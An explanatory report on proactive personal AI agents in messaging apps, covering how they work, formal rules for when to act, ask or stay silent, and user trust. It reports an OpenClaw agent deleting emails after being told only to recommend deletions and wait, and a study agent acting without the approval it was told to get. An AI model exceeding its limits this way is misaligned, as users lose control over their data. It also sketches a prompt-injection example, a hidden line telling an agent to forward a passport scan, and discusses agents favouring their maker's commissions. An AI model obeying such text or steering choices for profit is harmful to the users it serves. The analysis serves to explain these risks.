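# Proactive personal AI agents in messaging apps: autonomy, permissions and user trust

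## What proactive personal agents are and how they work

A proactive personal agent is an AI system that runs errands for one person. It connects to that person's email, calendar and other accounts, and it can start a task or send a message without being asked. The user messages it much as they would a friend, in WhatsApp, Apple's Messages or the maker's own chat app. At the start of 2026, the best-known example was OpenClaw, a program that people installed on their own computers. By December, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each had such an agent for ordinary customers, and start-ups offered others, such as Poke and Instinct.

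Much of the work is household and office administration. OpenAI calls its agents "dots", and its December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, describes some typical jobs. One dot flags an internet bill that has gone up and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a television now costs $300 less than the user paid a few weeks earlier, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. People could do all of this themselves, but few keep checking the price of something they have already bought.

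### Who starts, and who acts

Two questions separate these products from earlier AI systems: who starts the exchange, and who carries out the action?

With a reactive chatbot, the user has to start each exchange and carry out any action that follows. The original ChatGPT waits for a question, answers it and stops. If the answer is a draft email, the user still has to send it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, usually over several steps. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press explains in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that a chatbot can help word an email, whereas an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out a reply and send it.

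An agent may still wait for its user to make a request. For example, a user could ask ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, and it would use websites on its own computer to do so. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) used the word "proactively" for this product, which can mislead, because OpenAI meant that the system picked its own tools after the user typed a request.

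In the reverse arrangement, which is older, the software makes a suggestion and the person acts on it. Emu, an iPhone messaging app from 2014, scanned conversations as people typed. When one friend suggested lunch to another, Emu showed a small bubble without being asked, and made a calendar appointment only if one of them tapped it.

A proactive agent can both start the exchange and carry out the action. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at KAIST in South Korea and the University of Minnesota, defines proactivity as anticipatory behavior that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. The same product can be reactive at other moments, as when a dot works as a chatbot to answer a question about restaurants.

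Proactive agents also differ in how far they take a task once they start it. Oh and colleagues distinguish three depths: an agent can *prepare*, gathering material without showing it to anyone or changing anything; *suggest*, giving the user the result to review; or *execute*, acting without further confirmation. Autonomy is the general term for how much an agent does without a person's approval. An agent can be very proactive but have little autonomy. Meta and OpenAI have set up their products this way for spending money, so their agents may find a purchase, but the user approves it.

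### The working parts

Suppose a traveler has a Friday morning flight to Denver and a meeting there at 3 p.m. On Thursday evening the airline emails her that the flight is canceled. A few minutes later her agent texts her about the cancellation, offers a seat on a later flight that still lands before the meeting, and asks whether to book it. She answers yes, and the agent books it. This exchange involves seven parts of the system.

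**The messaging channel** carries the conversation between the traveler and the agent. Since October 28, 2026, some dot owners have been able to use iMessage or RCS, the successor to SMS on Android phones. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), an outside company, Linq, relays the texts. A dot can exchange texts only with its owner, and the arrangement gives OpenAI no access to the owner's other text conversations. The agent therefore cannot learn of the cancellation from the traveler's texts, and the airline's email has to reach it by another route.

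That route is a **connector**, a link that lets an agent read from or act in another service. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for its agent, including Gmail, Google Calendar, QuickBooks and Docusign. Switching one on grants the agent a permission, which is access or authority that the user may limit by service, action, task, amount or time. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse* says users can choose whether its agent can only read their email or also send it for them. Our traveler has let her agent read her email and calendar and sign in to the airline's website, as a dot can do with logins that its owner keeps in a password manager.

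**Stored memory** contains what the agent has saved about her, such as that she likes aisle seats, avoids flights before seven, and has an employer who pays for changes. A language model doesn't remember past conversations by itself, so the product has to save notes and add the relevant ones to the text the model reads. Some of these notes may be old, since Duet starts with the memory a user has already built up in Anthropic's Claude app, and a dot starts with ChatGPT's. Meta promises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, and lets users tell it to forget particular things.

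Something then has to set the agent running. For a chatbot the only **trigger** is a message from the user. A proactive agent has others:

- A schedule. Duet sends a short brief each morning on the most important items in the user's connected apps.
- An incoming event, such as the airline's email. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added a way for a change in a connected app to start an automation in ChatGPT, for example a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel.
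- A remembered goal. A user who is hunting for an apartment gives the agent a budget and a list of requirements, and it goes on checking listings until one fits.

Oh and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the agent reviews the user's situation unprompted and looks for something useful to do. Even if the airline had never written, the agent might have found the problem by comparing the traveler's calendar with the flight schedule. These reviews use computing time whether or not the agent finds anything.

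Once a trigger fires, the software around the language model, which engineers call the harness, collects the email, calendar entries, stored notes and a list of the available tools, and passes them to the model. The model's output determines the next step. Oh and colleagues describe this process as a loop.

The loop starts from $c_t$, the context at step $t$, which is all the information the agent has. A function $R$ condenses it into a description of the situation, $z_t = R(c_t)$, in this case that the traveler has no flight and must be in Denver by three. The agent's policy, $\pi_A$, uses the description and the context to choose an action, $a_t \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid z_t, c_t)$, such as a search for other flights. The "~" means that the policy draws the action from a range of possible ones with different probabilities, so the same email need not lead to the same step twice. The search returns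 new observations, $o_{t+1}$, in this case a list of seats. A function $U$ adds the action and the observations to the context, which gives $c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, and the loop runs again. On the next pass the action might be a text to the traveler, and her reply becomes another observation. Doing nothing also counts as an action, and is presumably the right one for most incoming email.

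A language model produces only text, so it needs a **tool call** to do anything else. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format, such as a flight search for Friday between two airports. The harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model. If the airline offers no connector, the agent can open the airline's website in a browser and fill in the form. Muse and the dots do this on computers in the cloud, so they can keep working after the user closes the app. OpenClaw uses the owner's own machine, where its tools can also work with files and run operating system commands.

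Booking the seat is also a tool call, but it costs money, so most consumer products send an approval request, a message that asks the user to allow or refuse one particular action before it happens. In a sample conversation on Anthropic's product page, Duet has filled in the county's health permit form for a café owner's new branch. It then shows a card with the $640 fee, buttons for approving the payment and for "not now", and a note that the request expires in eight minutes. The traveler's card would show the new flight and the difference in fare.

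The last step is **the report back**. The agent confirms the booking, gives the new times and, if it has permission to change the calendar, moves the entry. It should also leave a record, because oversight depends on one. Oversight is the user's ability to see what an agent is doing, stop it, and find out afterwards what it did. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a dot's profile in the ChatGPT app lets the user see current tasks, tasks the dot is monitoring in the background and finished tasks, and remove any that are no longer needed. The user can also pause the dot at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

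Oh and colleagues include a similar flight scenario in Proactivity-Gym, their simulated test environment for proactive agents. The agent works out a rebooking overnight and waits until the user wakes up in the morning to get approval. It then books the flight and later returns to the work it had postponed.

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. It works because the model receives both the traveler's instructions and the airline's email as text, and has no sure way of telling an order from a piece of information. A criminal could send the traveler a fake cancellation notice with a line in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to forward her passport scan to a certain address. The agent would read the line even though she couldn't see it. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, from the security company Trend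 Micro, explains that an attacker can also hide such text in a document's metadata, and that the danger applies to any agent that relies on a language model for its reasoning.

### Why a messaging thread

Agents could present their work as a dashboard or a daily email, but messaging has become the usual form, partly because people already know how to do it. Meta pitches talking to Muse as just like messaging another person, with no learning curve. Signing up for Poke requires only a phone number or a Telegram account.

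A thread also lets the agent write first. A chatbot on a web page cannot help someone who has not opened the page, while a text appears on the lock screen. M.G. Siegler, an investor and blogger, thinks this matters more than any other feature. He argues in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that people who can ask for anything often ask for nothing, the "blank page" problem, or try one idea they heard from a friend and then stop. Instinct messaged its users from the start with things it could do for them. Siegler's view is based on early testing of Muse and dots, and he warns that an agent that writes too often will annoy people into turning it off.

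The agent also looks like a personal contact in a list of conversations. It has a name and a picture, and its thread appears alongside threads with family and colleagues. Sood (2026) reported in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* that dots can send photos and voice notes as well as text. The journalist Casey Newton had a dot named Kicker, shaped like a pillowy blue cloud.

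The drawback is that a thread shows very little besides messages in the order they arrived. It does not show the access that the traveler granted in September, or an email that the agent filed away on Tuesday unless the agent mentioned it. To check either one, she has to leave the conversation. Someone who texts a dot in Apple's Messages, for example, has to open the ChatGPT app to see its list of tasks. Companies with their own chat app have more freedom in what they display, such as the payment card in Anthropic's sample conversation.

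### From Maes's assistants to Muse

The idea is more than thirty years old. In 1994 the computer scientist Pattie Maes described agents that would act as a "personal assistant" and learn to do so from the user and from agents that assisted other users. Several working prototypes already existed. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, quotes the passage as the original promise of the field and notes that Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, spoke of a digital butler.

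Such help was still narrow twenty years later, before large language models, as the messaging app Emu shows. According to MIT Technology Review's *Messaging App Adds an Assistant to the Conversation* (2014), its founders, one of whom had worked on Siri and the other of whom had run Yahoo Messenger's design team, trained the app on thousands of test messages. It analyzed single words, then the whole message, then the surrounding conversation, and combined the result with data from the phone's sensors. Unlike today's agents, Emu was limited to a fixed list of situations. It could help with plans for lunch or a film, share a person's location for half an hour, and reply automatically when its user seemed to be driving.

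OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, appeared in late 2025 and spread quickly in early 2026. Users run it on their own machines, choose its language model, and talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. Trend Micro's researchers found it similar to the older ChatGPT agent in most of its abilities, but they worried about its lasting memory and the lack of mandatory approval. Once the user has set goals and permissions, OpenClaw can do everything else by itself. The researchers judged it unsuitable for casual use.

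Poke offered something similar as a service, with nothing to install. The Interaction Company of California opened it to the public in March 2026 and announced on June 4 that Apple had approved it for the Messages app. AppleInsider (2026) reported that Poke was the first outside AI agent to get official access, through a platform Apple built for companies to chat with customers, and that Apple charges for each user. Poke answers email, sets reminders, tracks flight deals, checks people in for domestic flights and negotiates its own price with users.

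Instinct, an invitation-only assistant that people text, had Silicon Valley's attention by September 2026, and Siegler credits it with starting the wave that followed. Meta launched Muse on September 8, OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, and Anthropic opened a preview of Duet on October 21.

| Product | Public release | Where the user writes to it | Who could get it, at the latest date known |
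|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Late 2025 to early 2026 | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack | Anyone able to install it |
| Poke | March 2026 | Apple's Messages, Telegram | Anyone with a phone number or Telegram account (June) |
| Instinct | By September 2026 | Text messages | People with an invitation (September) |
| Muse | September 8, 2026 | Muse app, WhatsApp | Adults in the US, free for most uses (September); not yet in Europe (December) |
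| Dots | September 29, 2026 | ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft Teams; iMessage and RCS in beta for US Pro subscribers | Adults on ChatGPT Plus and Pro, and business customers, in supported regions including Europe (December) |
| Duet | October 21, 2026 | Duet app, Claude website | US subscribers to Claude Pro and Max, by waitlist (October) |

The dots have changed the most since their launch. At first, users needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to get a dot on a personal account, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get one. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the $20 Plus plan and to those countries. As of December 3, neither Muse nor Duet had reached European consumers, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

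The three large companies also target different customers. Meta says it built Muse for billions of people. According to *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), Anthropic aims Duet at professionals and small business owners, and the preview can handle sales forecasts and web apps as well as meetings. OpenAI began with office work. In Newton's early test, summarized in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot turned down a radio appearance that clashed with the calendar and drafted an email to a lawyer about vacation policy. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form after finding the office lease and reading city websites. The December announcement put internet bills and apartment hunting ahead of office work. OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address, so that a user can copy it on a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits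 everyone. A dot receives texts only from its owner, but these email threads will include other people.

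## Deciding when to act, ask or stay silent

When an airline cancels a flight, the traveler's AI agent can book a later one immediately, text the traveler first, or leave her to find the cancellation notice herself. Researchers began working out rules for this choice in the 1990s, with programs that sorted mail and scheduled meetings.

### Maes's two thresholds

Maes's 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, divided the design of a personal assistant into two problems, competence and trust. Competence concerns how the agent learns when to help, what to help with and how, while trust concerns whether users feel comfortable delegating tasks to it, according to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes. A year earlier, *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had described a mechanism that addressed both. Two prototypes from the MIT Media Lab,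 a mail clerk and a calendar manager, learned a user's habits by watching.

The mail clerk stored each email together with what the user did with it, for example that a message from a certain mailing list went into a certain folder. When a new message arrived, the program found the most similar stored cases and predicted the action they favored. It also computed a confidence level:

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_p/n_p}{d_o/n_o}\right)\times\frac{n_p+n_o}{N}$$

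$N$ is the number of cases the program consults, say five. Of the cases similar enough to count, $n_p$ have the predicted action and $n_o$ have a different one. The distances $d_p$ and $d_o$ measure how much the new email differs from the nearest case of each kind. Suppose four of the five similar emails went into the folder, the nearest at a distance of 0.5, and the user deleted the fifth, at a distance of 1. The confidence in filing the new email is then (1 − 0.125) × 1, or 0.875.

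The user set two confidence thresholds for each type of action. The program offered a suggestion when its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold. When its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and recorded what it had done. Because the thresholds were separate for each type of action, the user could require more confidence for actions that were harder to reverse.

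Ben Shneiderman, a leading critic of such agents, had argued that a highly autonomous agent would leave people feeling that they had lost control. Maes and Kozierok agreed that this was likely if the agent was sophisticated from the start. Their agent began with little knowledge, so its user could watch its suggestions improve before letting it act. It could also explain a suggestion by pointing to similar cases. In tests with simulated users, seven calendar agents worked through several months' worth of meeting problems. Their predictions became mostly correct, and the agents had low confidence in almost all the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected slower progress with real people, who are less consistent.

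The confidence level measures how well past cases agree. It doesn't reflect how serious a mistake would be, so the user had to allow for that when choosing the thresholds.

### Horvitz's rule

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to derive the thresholds for acting, asking or staying silent from the benefits and drawbacks of each outcome. In 2026, Mutlu, a professor who teaches interaction design, still presented the paper as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

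Horvitz's test program, LookOut, ran alongside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule a meeting, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was moderate, LookOut asked the user first. If it was high, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could correct and save. In one mode, LookOut asked through an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "yeah" or "go away".

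Horvitz wanted LookOut to have the manner of a "courteous butler", and much of the design went into limiting the disruption from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't find a definite day and time in the email, it displayed the most relevant week. If the user didn't answer its question, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz also measured how long people looked at an email before turning to the calendar. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut delayed its offers to match.

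The rule behind LookOut compares expected utilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action, given the evidence. The user either has the goal, $G$, or does not, $\neg G$, and the agent either acts, $A$, or does not, $\neg A$, which makes four outcomes, each with a value $u$. The expected utility of a choice is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

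$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{silence}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The agent should act when the first is larger. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The threshold $p^*$ is the harm from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a wanted one. If the harm is four times the benefit, the agent should act only when it is at least 80% sure that the user wants the action.

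Asking is a third option, with its own expected utility. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but asking before a wanted action is slightly worse than just doing it. Asking therefore tends to be best for middling values of $p$, so there are two thresholds instead of one, as in Maes's agents. LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold is still assuming some set of utilities, even if they haven't worked them out.

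### A worked example

Suppose a colleague emails to propose lunch on Thursday, and the agent could accept and put it on the calendar. Accepting is worth 10 points if the user wants to go. If she doesn't, it costs 40, because she has to back out of a lunch she seems to have agreed to. A question costs 1 point for the interruption, and silence is worth 0. Assume that she answers any question correctly, so that after asking, the agent accepts only if she wants the lunch. Then:

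- acting yields $10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$
- asking yields $10p - 1$

The agent should stay silent when $p$ is below 0.1, because asking is then worth less than silence. It should act when $p$ is above 0.975, because the value of acting, $50p - 40$, then exceeds the value of asking, $10p - 1$. Between those thresholds, it should ask.

Now suppose she is concentrating on something else, so a question reduces the payoff by 4. Asking then yields $10p - 4$, and the limits become 0.4 and 0.9.

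| Chance she wants the lunch | Value of acting | Value of asking at a cost of 1 | Best choice | Value of asking at a cost of 4 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −37.5 | −0.5 | Silence | −3.5 | Silence |
| 0.30 | −25 | 2 | Ask | −1 | Silence |
| 0.60 | −10 | 5 | Ask | 2 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 8.5 | Ask | 5.5 | Act |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.9 | Act | 5.9 | Act |

More disruptive interruptions therefore justify both more silence and more action without asking. When the user is busy, the agent should do more by itself, because a question can disrupt the user more than it helps if a mistake is unlikely. Let $b$ be the benefit of a wanted action, $h$ the harm of an unwanted one and $q$ the disruption from a question. The agent should ask when the probability that the user wants the action is between $q/b$ and $1 - q/h$. In this example, the two limits meet at 0.8 when $q$ is 8, and asking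 is never the best choice for any larger $q$.

### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of $p$. If the agent estimates 0.98 for a class of lunches that the user wants only three times in four, it will accept them all and lose an average of 2.5 points each time, when asking would have gained 6.5. An estimate that is too low does less damage here, since the worst result is a missed lunch worth 10 points, but it is harder to discover. Users will complain about an unwanted lunch, but if the agent stays silent, they may never know that it could have helped. LookOut partly addressed this by saving an email as an example of one that called for scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. This works only for things people eventually do for themselves.

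Current agents also may not produce a $p$ to check. LookOut's classifier produced one for every email, but in the loop that Oh and colleagues describe, the language model chooses an action from a description of the situation without having to state a probability. A developer can have the model state one, but should then compare its estimates with what users accept and refuse.

The harm from a wrong decision also varies by person and by hour. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed action does. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip of the late 1990s, grew out of a research project called Lumière. *Making Agents Less Annoying* notes with some irony that Lumière had a "volume control" that let people change how sure the system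 had to be before it offered help.

This simple form of the rule also doesn't account for how many questions the user has already answered. The twentieth question of the day probably burdens her more than the first, and by then she may approve without reading, which is one effect of approval fatigue. If she wrongly approves one unwanted action in ten, asking yields $10p - 4(1-p) - 1 = 14p - 5$, so it is better than silence only when $p$ is above about 0.36, instead of 0.1.

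These points all concern the user, but an agent's work can also burden other people. 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, describes a couple who appeared on the stadium's big screen at the US Open tennis tournament and asked Instinct to get them the clip. Instinct spent about 18 hours contacting the organizers, searching for recordings and questioning customer service before it reached the staff who edited the video. A calculation based only on the couple's utilities would leave out the time those employees spent on the request. Asking the couple for approval wouldn't help, because the time lost isn't theirs. The agent should add other people's losses to the harm if the user doesn't want the action, and subtract them from the benefit if the user does. If accepting the lunch is worth 10 to the user but a third person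 loses 15, the agent shouldn't accept even when $p$ is 1.

### Actions that cannot be undone

A wrong guess by LookOut left an unwanted window on the screen. A 2026 agent can send an email or buy a ticket, and Horvitz's formula covers these cases as long as the harm is set high enough. If the benefit stays at 10 and the burden of a question at 1, the agent should file an email without asking whenever $p$ is above 0.5, assuming the user can correct a misfiled email with 2 points of effort. For a nonrefundable ticket, where a useless purchase does 400 points of harm, the threshold rises to 0.9975.

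Verifying that an agent is right 99.75% of the time is hard. By a standard rule of thumb, you would need about 1,200 similar cases without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 400, and a personal agent may book only a few flights a year for its user. Data from other users would help, but their tastes and budgets differ. A rule that the agent always asks before taking costly and irreversible actions is therefore more sensible than a very high threshold that nobody can check it has reached.

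A reversible action is safe only if someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. Suppose an unwanted action does 2 points of harm if the user spots and undoes it, and 40 if they don't. If the user spots three mistakes in four, the average harm is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 40, or 11.5, and the threshold for acting rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. The report that Maes and Kozierok's agents kept was therefore a safeguard, because a user who read it could catch errors while they were still easy to fix, and could also tell the agent not to repeat an action.

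The agent can often do the reversible part of a job and leave the rest to the user. It can draft an email without sending it, or find a seat without paying for it. One of Horvitz's twelve principles is to prefer "doing less" correctly when the system is unsure.

Staying silent can also have irreversible consequences. In a conversation with the podcast host Patrick O'Shaughnessy, published in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), Shinn describes how Instinct might phone its user five minutes before a three o'clock deadline for signing a contract and offer to send an email that brings the contract to the top of the inbox. A phone call is about the most intrusive thing an agent can do short of acting, but missing the deadline would be worse.

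### The case for speaking first

The strongest champions of proactive agents think that silence, treated so far as neutral, hurts users because people often don't know what to ask for. Siegler's "blank page" argument applies beyond a user's first day, since he thinks prompts from the agent both get people started and keep them going. His own agents have reminded him to answer a message by the deadline stated in it, and have found old emails relevant to a question in a thread. He could have done these things himself, but found them so tedious that he tended to put them off until it was too late.

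Shinn gives the example of forgotten subscriptions. A user who wants to save money can let Instinct go through their bank transactions, and it asks about services they haven't used for months. Many people only then realize that they are still paying for them.

Some older research supports offering information unprompted. Rhodes and Maes (2000) built three programs that displayed information related to whatever a person was doing, without being asked. They concluded that people retrieved and used more information this way than they would have with a search engine. But these programs only displayed information unobtrusively, which is very different from texting someone or canceling a service.

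Suppose, in the worked example, that silence loses 5 points whenever the user would have wanted help, for instance because they pay another month's fee for the forgotten subscription. The expected value of silence becomes $-5p$, so asking is better than silence from a probability of about 0.07, down from 0.1. The upper limit for asking stays at 0.975, because the value of silence doesn't affect the choice between asking and acting. The fact that people don't know what to ask for is therefore a good reason for an agent to make more suggestions, but not to do more without approval.

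Siegler and Shinn both accept the common objection that unwanted prompts drive people away. Siegler warns that people may turn off a service whose suggestions are "creepy", meaning they draw too obviously on what it knows about the user. According to 投中网, Shinn considers deciding when to contact people and when to keep quiet one of the harder problems, because too many reminders are annoying and a missed one also does harm. Model benchmark scores are little help with this. He tries each new feature himself, then gives it to his team and a small group of early users before releasing it. Neely (2026), an enthusiastic user, wrote in *Instinct invite* that some of Instinct's suggestions were intuitive and that others "genuinely caught me off guard".

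The agent should also treat creepiness differently from interruption. If a question would interrupt a busy user, the agent has more reason to act without asking. But if a question would reveal that the agent has been reading her medical emails, acting on them without asking would be at least as unsettling, so the penalty should apply to both asking and acting. With a penalty of 3 points on each, asking becomes worthwhile only above 0.4, while the threshold for acting remains 0.975, so the agent should ask less often but not act more often.

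### The 2026 framework

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh and colleagues bring this earlier work together for agents that run on language models. They set three objectives. Task capability means anticipating what the user needs and doing the work correctly. Temporal allocation means using computing power at the right times, given what is available and when the user needs the result. Trust is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it. The best design, $A$, is the one that maximizes a weighted sum of its scores, $S$, on the three:

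$$\max_A \; \lambda_{TC}S_{TC}(A) + \lambda_{TA}S_{TA}(A) + \lambda_{TR}S_{TR}(A)$$

The weights $\lambda$ are positive and add up to one. Unlike Horvitz's rule, this formula compares whole designs, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to accept Thursday's lunch. A high score on one objective can also make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, a design that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 ties with one that scores 0.7 on all three objectives, even if the 0.3 is for trust. Oh and colleagues argue that useful work may be of little benefit if it undermines trust, which suggests that a minimum score for each objective would fit their view better than a sum.

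Under these principles they describe two technical layers. One consists of five design choices:

- whether the help belongs to the user's current task or another one
- how soon the user will need it
- what triggers it
- when the agent does the work
- how far it goes, from preparing to suggesting to executing

The other layer carries out those choices. Its model of the situation tracks the user's goals, attention and deadlines, and separates facts, such as an explicit permission, from guesses, such as whether the user is paying attention. The harness keeps a list of unfinished work and controls whether a result stays private, goes to the user for review or takes effect.

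The framework mainly adds to Horvitz's rule by separating when the agent does the work from when it contacts the user. Horvitz had already recommended delaying messages in 1999, and *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), also from Microsoft Research, weighed the harm of interrupting someone with an email alert against the harm of holding it back. Oh and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the work itself, which an agent can do overnight and present in the morning. If there is a 0.3 chance that the user wants a suggestion, the agent should say nothing in the middle of a meeting, when a question subtracts 4 points. If it prepares the work and asks at lunch, when a question subtracts 1 point, the expected value is 2 points, minus any loss from the delay and the cost of computing.

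Shinn expects total demand for computing from personal agents to be 100 to 1,000 times that of reactive AI, with more than 90% of the text they process coming from background work that users never see. Instinct therefore runs a task immediately only if someone is waiting for it, and batches jobs such as checking calendars and summarizing email. Shinn says batching makes some of these jobs three to eight times as efficient.

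The framework also treats trust as changing from one decision to the next. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent estimate trust partly from how much the user lets it do. Their example is a software developer who lets the agent edit test code freely but reviews every change to the application itself. If, after several errors, the developer starts reviewing the test edits too, trust has probably fallen, and the agent should go back to suggesting changes.

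An agent can lose trust even when it correctly guesses what the user wants. In a study by Oh and colleagues with 30 participants, trust dropped sharply after an agent did the correct thing without the approval it had been told to get. The lunch example leaves out this loss because it gives a wanted action 10 points whether or not the agent asked. If acting without permission subtracts more than 1 point for lost trust, and asking a question subtracts 1, asking is better than acting at every value of $p$, even when the agent is certain.

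## What trusting an agent involves, and whose interests it serves

The people who lost trust in Oh and colleagues' agent when it skipped an approval evidently wanted more from it than correct work. A traveler who lets an agent book her flights also needs it to stop and ask when she has told it to, and to choose airlines for her benefit rather than its maker's.

### Competence, limits and loyalty

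Management researchers have drawn similar distinctions. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity support that willingness. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, so you might trust a mechanic with your car but not with your taxes. Benevolence is wanting to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles you find acceptable.

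Mayer and colleagues were thinking of coworkers and managers, and a manager's competence, integrity and benevolence all belong to one person. With a personal agent, they are divided between the software and the company behind it. The software can be competent, and it can respect the limits a user has set, which is the closest a program comes to integrity. It is strange to expect benevolence from a program, but the company decides what the program favors and has interests of its own, so the user has to ask whether that company is loyal to her.

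An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, mention a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails after she had told it to recommend deletions and wait. Even if all the emails were junk, the agent had ignored its limits. A safeguard can likewise help with one of these and not the others. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, concedes that Meta's agent "can and will still make mistakes", and describes a separate program that checks what Muse sends out and that Muse can't override. That program can block a harmful action, but it doesn't make Muse better at choosing flights or affect whether Meta earns money from the airline.

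Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking one, such as by giving an agent your card number. People often use things they don't trust, because the stakes are low or the alternatives are worse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by October 21, 2026. That figure includes both people who asked for a recipe once and people who let Muse buy furniture. The access people grant is better evidence of trust, but it is imperfect, since a user who approves every request may have stopped reading them.

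### Matching trust to the task

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) examines how designers can help people develop calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, where people stop checking a system that still needs checking, while too little leads to disuse, where they do by hand what the system would have done well.

Lee and See add that trust should be specific to the function and the moment. Suppose an agent gets 98% of grocery orders right but only 80% of restaurant bookings. Each mistake costs its user $10, and checking catches every mistake but takes a dollar's worth of her time. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so she should check the restaurant bookings but not the grocery orders.

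If she concludes from weeks of good grocery orders that the agent is 95% reliable at everything, she won't check restaurant bookings either. She then loses an average of $2 on each booking to save $1 of effort. If she concludes from a ruined anniversary dinner that it's only 80% reliable at everything, she'll check the groceries too, and spend $1 of effort on each order to avoid an average loss of 20 cents. A messaging thread probably encourages this error, because the agent has the same name and manner for both jobs.

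People can calibrate their trust in a system using information about its performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See relate these to ability, integrity and benevolence. Our user will learn about performance from experience, since she notices when the agent books dinner for the wrong night. She can learn something about its limits by seeing whether it asks when it should. But she will learn very little about its purpose this way. If the agent chooses a restaurant that pays its maker over the best one, she will probably still have a pleasant evening and trust the agent more.

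### Whose butler is it?

Azhar is no skeptic about personal agents. His own, which runs on OpenClaw, looked for a helper for his mother and got him a refund for a faulty headphone cable. His objection to Muse concerns money. In September 2026, Zuckerberg told developers that Meta would take a small fee from transactions, and Expedia is one of the companies that signed up. Azhar prefers to buy flights directly from the airline, and most of his hotel rooms from Hotels.com. If Expedia pays Meta, he asks, whose preference will Muse follow? He expects the butler's loyalty to "follow the coin". (Hotels.com belongs to Expedia's parent company, so the flights are his better example.)

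Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about it and has interests of its own. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to AI systems that act for consumers. A simple formula shows how it could work. Suppose the software ranks each option $i$ by

$$\text{score}_i = v_i + \lambda c_i$$

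where $v_i$ is what the option is worth to the user after she has paid for it, $c_i$ is the commission it brings the agent's maker, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that commission. For a loyal agent, $\lambda$ is 0. Now suppose one flight leaves the traveler $100 better off and pays no commission, while another leaves her $92 better off and pays $20. If $\lambda$ is above 0.4, the agent picks the second flight. She loses $8, the maker gains $20, and she still gets to Denver on time.

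If engineers test several versions of the agent and keep the one that earns the most per user, they may end up with a version that favors paying sellers, even if nobody at the company chose $\lambda$ deliberately.

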